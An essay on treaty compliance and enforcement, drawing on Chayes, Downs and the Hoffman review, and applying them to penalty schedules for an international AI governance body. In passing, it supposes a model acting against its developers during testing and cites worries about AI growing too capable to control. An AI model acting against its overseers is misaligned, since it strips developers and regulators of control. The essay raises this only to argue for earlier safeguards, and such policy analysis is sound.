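Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, argued in the early 1990s that states keep most of their treaty commitments and seldom break one on purpose. In their view, breaches mostly happen because a rule is unclear, a government lacks the means to carry it out, or social and economic conditions change. Punishment does nothing about these causes. It is also expensive, loses the punisher goodwill, and usually works only against weak states. The Chayeses preferred better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about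 what each state is doing. They thought openness could deter even deliberate cheating, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They compare states to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. States choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, left room for the number of weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, so neither side had much to gain by cheating.

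A treaty is "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In one worked example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and if one cheats, both go back to high tariffs for a number of rounds. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. With deeper cuts, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. These figures come from assumed payoffs, but the pattern should hold wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

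Neither a high compliance rate nor the rarity of punishment can settle the dispute. Both sides expect high compliance, and *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) points out that nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

A better test is whether states attach penalties to the treaties that require the most from them. Downs and two colleagues scored the enforcement and depth (how much a treaty requires) of 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified a sanction, a fine or domestic enforcement. Enforcement and depth were strongly correlated, at 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement began, whatever the cause. The result also shows only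 how much enforcement governments believed they needed, and they could have been wrong.

World trade rules fit the same pattern. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation take effect unless every member objected.

Some breaches are plainly deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came to nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. Navies able to build these ships could also work out their weight, so a lack of capacity does not explain the breaches.

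The end of the Cold War is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe and START cut nuclear warheads by 40%, yet neither had enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they appear. That is plausible for START, but less so for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended.

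The evidence favours Downs and colleagues on commitments that are burdensome to keep, and the Chayeses on much of the rest. For AI, which view applies depends largely on who has to comply. A small state that hosts a data centre but has no inspectors needs help. A frontier developer has money and skilled engineers, so it can hardly blame a missing log or a skipped test on a lack of means. It may be unable to build a required safeguard if nobody yet knows how, but it can still avoid a breach by not releasing the model.

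*The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2021) concludes that compliance improves more when regulators combine the two main approaches, one based on costs and benefits and the other on what people consider appropriate, than when they rely on one. Downs warns that if financial help arrives only after a breach, other states may conclude that breaking the rules is not a serious problem. An AI body should therefore offer training before a duty begins. It could also promise to answer any question about a rule within 30 days, and then reject confusion as an excuse from a developer that never asked.

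### The Hoffman review

The broadest evidence on enforcement comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically. The review covered 53 treaties, as Mathieu Poirier, one of its authors, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

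The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). They then looked at whether results varied with a treaty's subject and design.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In those five areas, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for the Paris declaration, which relies on publication.

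The reviewers counted a treaty as having an enforcement mechanism if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence. This is close to the kind of enforcement power that matters for an AI body. However, according to Nautilus, trade and finance treaties worked with or without such a mechanism.

The finding deserves some weight, but less than the review gives it. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already intend to comply, so some of the effect attributed to penalties may come from those intentions. Only some of the 53 treaties are outside trade and finance, and fewer still have penalties, so a handful of treaties could account for the result. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included a planned comparison by enforcement mechanism, which makes a chance finding less likely.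 But its examples of enforcement mechanisms included "naming and shaming" as well as fines, a broader definition than the one Poirier later gave.

The Z-statistic also measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. An estimated treaty effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2. If another study found the same effect with four times as much data, its standard error would be about 0.5 and its Z about 4.

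The timing of the effects raises the most doubt about relying on penalties. Studies that measured from a treaty's signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Penalties normally become available only once the treaty is in force. States may have changed their behaviour early because they expected the penalties, or the attention and bargaining around the signing may have caused most of the change.

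Some agreements work without enforcement, so Poirier and Hoffman go too far in concluding that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without it. States that agree on a common form for incident reports all benefit from using it and gain nothing by using a different one. Downs puts agreements of this kind, such as notification procedures for nuclear accidents, among those that need no punishment. A limit on profitable models does need enforcement, because each developer gains by breaking it while the others comply.

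### How large a penalty has to be

The condition for a deposit applies to any penalty on a developer that cares only about money:

chance of being caught and penalised × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose that a developer gains $2 billion by releasing a model without the required safeguards, and has a 15% chance of being caught and penalised. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $13.3 billion ($2 billion divided by 0.15). The harm to others does not affect this figure. Downs and colleagues similarly argue that, between states, a punishment that matches the victim's loss may be fair, but it deters only if the violator loses at least as much as it gained.

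The 15% could come from a 50% chance that someone detects the breach, a 60% chance that the body then makes a finding, and a 50% chance that anyone collects the money. A lower probability at any stage raises the necessary penalty, and so does delay. If the developer expects to pay three years later and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the penalty must exceed $17.7 billion.

No existing regulator could impose a $13.3 billion penalty, and a company with $10 billion of assets could not pay it. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which at a 15% chance of being collected would deter only gains below $90 million. Raising the chance of collecting a penalty is more practical. If compulsory logs and protected whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to 90%, and a deposit made collection certain, the overall chance would be 54% and a penalty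 of just over $3.7 billion would be enough.

Experimental evidence also favours likelier penalties over larger ones. Sousa (2010) tested a game in which players could contribute to a shared fund or free-ride, and found that punishment failed to sustain cooperation when it was unlikely to take effect. Companies can easily dismiss a penalty that nobody has ever paid, although those with legal departments may assess the risk less emotionally than players in an experiment.

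### When deterrence is the wrong tool

Even a well-designed penalty will not prevent every breach. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance a year of breaking a rule despite the penalty. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64%. That may be a good result for late reports, but it is a failure for an irreversible harm, such as the release of a model that helps people make a biological weapon, because the fine would come after the damage.

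Some developers would also be impossible to deter. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, and one that expects to build the most powerful technology in history may think no court will be able to punish it.

The alternative is to stop an activity before it can do harm. Scher and colleagues take this approach furthest. They argue that the hardest problems in controlling AI may appear only once it is too capable for people to recover from them. They would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. They concede that the agreement they propose would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry. Those costs would be hard to justify for harms that money can repair.

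When the body should halt a model depends on when the developer would lose control of it. A developer can keep testing a hosted model until release and take it offline afterwards, so the body can wait until tests show a danger. With open weights, the last chance to act is just before publication. If the concern is that a model could act against its developers during testing, the limit has to apply to training, because waiting until just before publication would be too late.

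### The main design choices

An automatic measure takes effect once a stated event happens, as the payout limits do when a bank's capital falls too low. This protects the body from lobbying over each case, but it also means that mistaken evidence can trigger a penalty. When information is poor, Downs recommends requiring more evidence before punishing a violation, and then imposing a larger penalty. He notes that politicians find this hard to defend because it can look as if they are ignoring violations.

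An AI body should use automatic measures when the facts are simple, such as when a report has not arrived. A panel should decide cases that depend on a test score. As with a public listing, the consequence should then follow unless a large majority of members objects.

The body should normally direct consequences at the company, because the company made the decision and can repair the model. It should direct them at the state if the state's regulator does nothing about a finding for, say, 30 days. A state may fail to act without its leaders having decided that it should. Downs observes that the officials who carry out a treaty may find it easier to do less than they could. The body should therefore ask the government for its reasons before taking away any of the state's rights.

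Severe penalties and broad membership are hard to combine. States that fear a penalty stay out. As membership grows, those that join have less reason to punish a violator, because each can leave the punishment to others. In the Hoffman review, treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. But trade measures need enough members to pass Barrett's critical number, the point at which a state is better off joining than staying out.

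A sensible solution is to split the agreement. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends narrow regimes for particular problems, such as AI in armed conflict. For cyberattacks, every state could join a system for reporting incidents, and a smaller group of states with large markets, chip factories or frontier developers could also accept penalties.

Others prefer to start with a weak agreement that includes everybody and strengthen it later. Downs examined 21 environmental agreements and doubts that this process is reliable. He also finds that enforcement is less of an obstacle to expanding an agreement than critics of enforcement believe. AI developers release new models every few months, which is another reason not to rely on gradual strengthening.

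Speed and a fair hearing conflict less if the body can impose a temporary measure before the hearing. A small on-call panel could order the measure within a day or two, hear the developer within two weeks, and let the measure lapse after 30 days unless the full panel renews it. This would fill the gap in the EU's rules on interim measures.

Every other measure also needs a condition for ending it. A restriction should end when an outside test confirms the repair, and the body should be required to run that test within a fixed period of the developer's request. Otherwise a developer could fix its model in a week and wait months for an inspector.

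### A graduated response

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes escalating consequences for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to use. The paper argues that restricting open-weight models drives their use into places that nobody supervises, and governments should instead control the chips that run them. New chips would produce signed records of how much computing they had done. Scrutiny would increase if a record was missing, a pattern of use was unexplained, a credible outside report came in, or a training run exceeded an agreed threshold.

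Under Gomes's proposal, a first breach would lead to compulsory repairs and extra monitoring. If the breach continued, the body would suspend the violator's certificate, which would restrict the violator's connections to approved computing infrastructure. For serious or repeated breaches, the body would refer the case to a separate enforcement body. States could then jointly impose export controls and cut off access to shared computing power. Gomes acknowledges that this last step depends on the states.

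The ladder suits breaches that do little harm while the body works through the steps. It also gives a cooperative developer several chances to fix a breach. But the middle step works only if most useful computing power is inside the approved system, and older chips would stay outside it for years.

A bigger difficulty is that the early steps depend mainly on how long a breach has lasted. Gomes allows a serious breach to be referred, but referral is slow, and a dangerous model needs to be halted quickly and temporarily. A better schedule would base the first measure on the danger and later measures on how the party in breach responds.

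| Breach | First measure | If it continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late or missing report | Notice with 14 days to reply | Automatic loss of part of the deposit | The report arrives |
| A missing safeguard, with moderate danger | Repair plan and extra monitoring | Public listing, then suspension of the certificate | An outside test confirms the repair |
| A missing safeguard, with grave danger | Temporary limit on access, or a halt, for up to 30 days | Members close their markets and the developer loses its deposit | An outside test, or expiry if the panel does not renew it |
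| A state that ignores a finding | Request for reasons within 30 days | Loss of votes and new chip deliveries | Its regulator acts on the finding |

Gomes also suggests safeguards against abuse. Several parties would have to authorise any remote restriction on chips, much as arming some nuclear weapons requires more than one person's agreement. Independent reviewers would hear challenges, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them. These safeguards matter most for chips, because a government that could switch off computers remotely might use that power against a competitor or a critic.

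### One breach handled by three bodies

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model, and an outside laboratory then finds that the model can break into 55% of a set of simulated bank networks. Above the agreed threshold of 40%, a developer must verify the identity of customers who want help with hacking and watch for attacks. This developer does neither. It has broken the rule, though nobody can be sure of that on the first day.

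All the days below are assumptions, counted from the laboratory's report. The second and third bodies have 40 member states, including the developer's own.

| | Advisory panel | Board with public lists | Treaty body with trade measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer | None | Day 5, from the secretariat | Day 2, from the secretariat |
| Temporary measure | None | None | Day 3, ordered by a duty panel of three; in force on day 5 through the home regulator |
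| Second test | None | Day 40, by another laboratory | Day 25, by another laboratory |
| Conclusion | Day 120, a brief by scientists that names nobody | Day 60, a finding by two-thirds of the member states | Day 30, a finding by an independent panel |
| Main consequence | Day 180, a discussion between governments | Day 90, bank supervisors and procurement offices in 15 countries restrict use | Day 45, all members must close their markets if the safeguards are still missing |
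| Safeguards in place | Day 200, with the next model | Day 150 | Day 42 |
| End of the measures | Nothing to end | Day 180, removal from the list | Day 50, after an outside test |

The advisory panel works like the UN's. Governments would discuss its brief, however good, at a meeting like the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which convenes once a year, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Someone who reports a danger at a random time of year would wait six months on average for the next meeting. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* (2026) reports the UN panel's warning that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. In this case the developer eventually adds the safeguards for its own reasons. A national regulator could have used the brief to act sooner, but had no duty to.

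The board's list gets a real result by putting pressure on the developer, which wants valuable customers such as banks and ministries back. In this kind of case, however, careful customers leave while criminals keep their accounts, so the list does nothing about the danger until the developer gives in. Bank supervisors in the other 25 countries never react, because no rule obliges them to.

The treaty body limits the danger before hearing arguments about the breach. From day 5, the developer must refuse hacking requests from customers it has not identified, while everyone else can keep using the model. The developer's lawyers get a hearing on day 12. The safeguards are ready three days before the trade measure would have closed markets to the developer, so that measure never takes effect. The developer loses its deposit on day 120, after an unsuccessful appeal.

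The temporary limit is narrow because the first test may be wrong. Suppose a real breach causes $5 million of damage a day and, as in the earlier example, one positive test means a 30% chance of a breach. Stopping all the damage for the 20 days before the second test would prevent an expected $30 million of it. If taking the whole model offline costs an innocent developer and its customers $10 million a day, the expected cost of a mistake is $140 million (20 × $10 million × 70%), so the body should not do it unless the likely damage is several times greater. If the narrow limit costs them $1 million a day, the expected cost is $14 million and the limit is worthwhile.

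At $5 million a day, open access to the unsafe model would cost $1 billion under the advisory panel, $750 million under the board and $25 million under the treaty body. The treaty body's figure depends more on the developer's home state than on the treaty. If the home government refused to apply the limit, as the American or Chinese government might well do, the other 39 members would close their markets on day 45. Attackers could still reach the model through the home market, and the loss of foreign sales might not change the developer's mind until, say, day 110. The damage would then be $550 million, not much better than under the board.

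### Signs that a schedule is failing

The absence of penalties can mean that the threat works or that nobody believes in it. Looking at who discovers the breaches can help distinguish the two. If journalists, victims and company blogs keep revealing cases that the body missed, developers have probably noticed that the chance of detection is low.

Perfect compliance should also arouse suspicion, because members may have chosen easy rules, as in the orchestra example. One clear warning sign would be a threshold that rises shortly before a powerful member's new model would have crossed it. Another would be a rise in the number of accepted explanations, which helped produce the European Systemic Risk Board's high grades.

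It is also useful to check who has been penalised. Wildlife trade suspensions fall on developing countries. If an AI body similarly penalised only small developers and weak states while most of the dangerous models came from elsewhere, its schedule would reflect power instead of risk.

A developer that sets aside money for a fine before it releases a model has decided that the breach is worth the price. This can show the body, before any case, that the fine has failed to deter. The body should then raise the chance of a penalty or move to a measure that the developer cannot pay its way out of, such as withholding the certificate.

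Problems late in a case are easier to overlook. If the panel keeps renewing temporary limits without making a finding, it is punishing the developer without a hearing. Other developers have less reason to fix their models if restrictions remain long after a developer has fixed its own. The body should publish how many days each case takes from the first report to the first measure, and from the fix to the end of the restrictions. If the first figure is longer than the usual time between a model and its successor, the body is regulating models that developers have already replaced.
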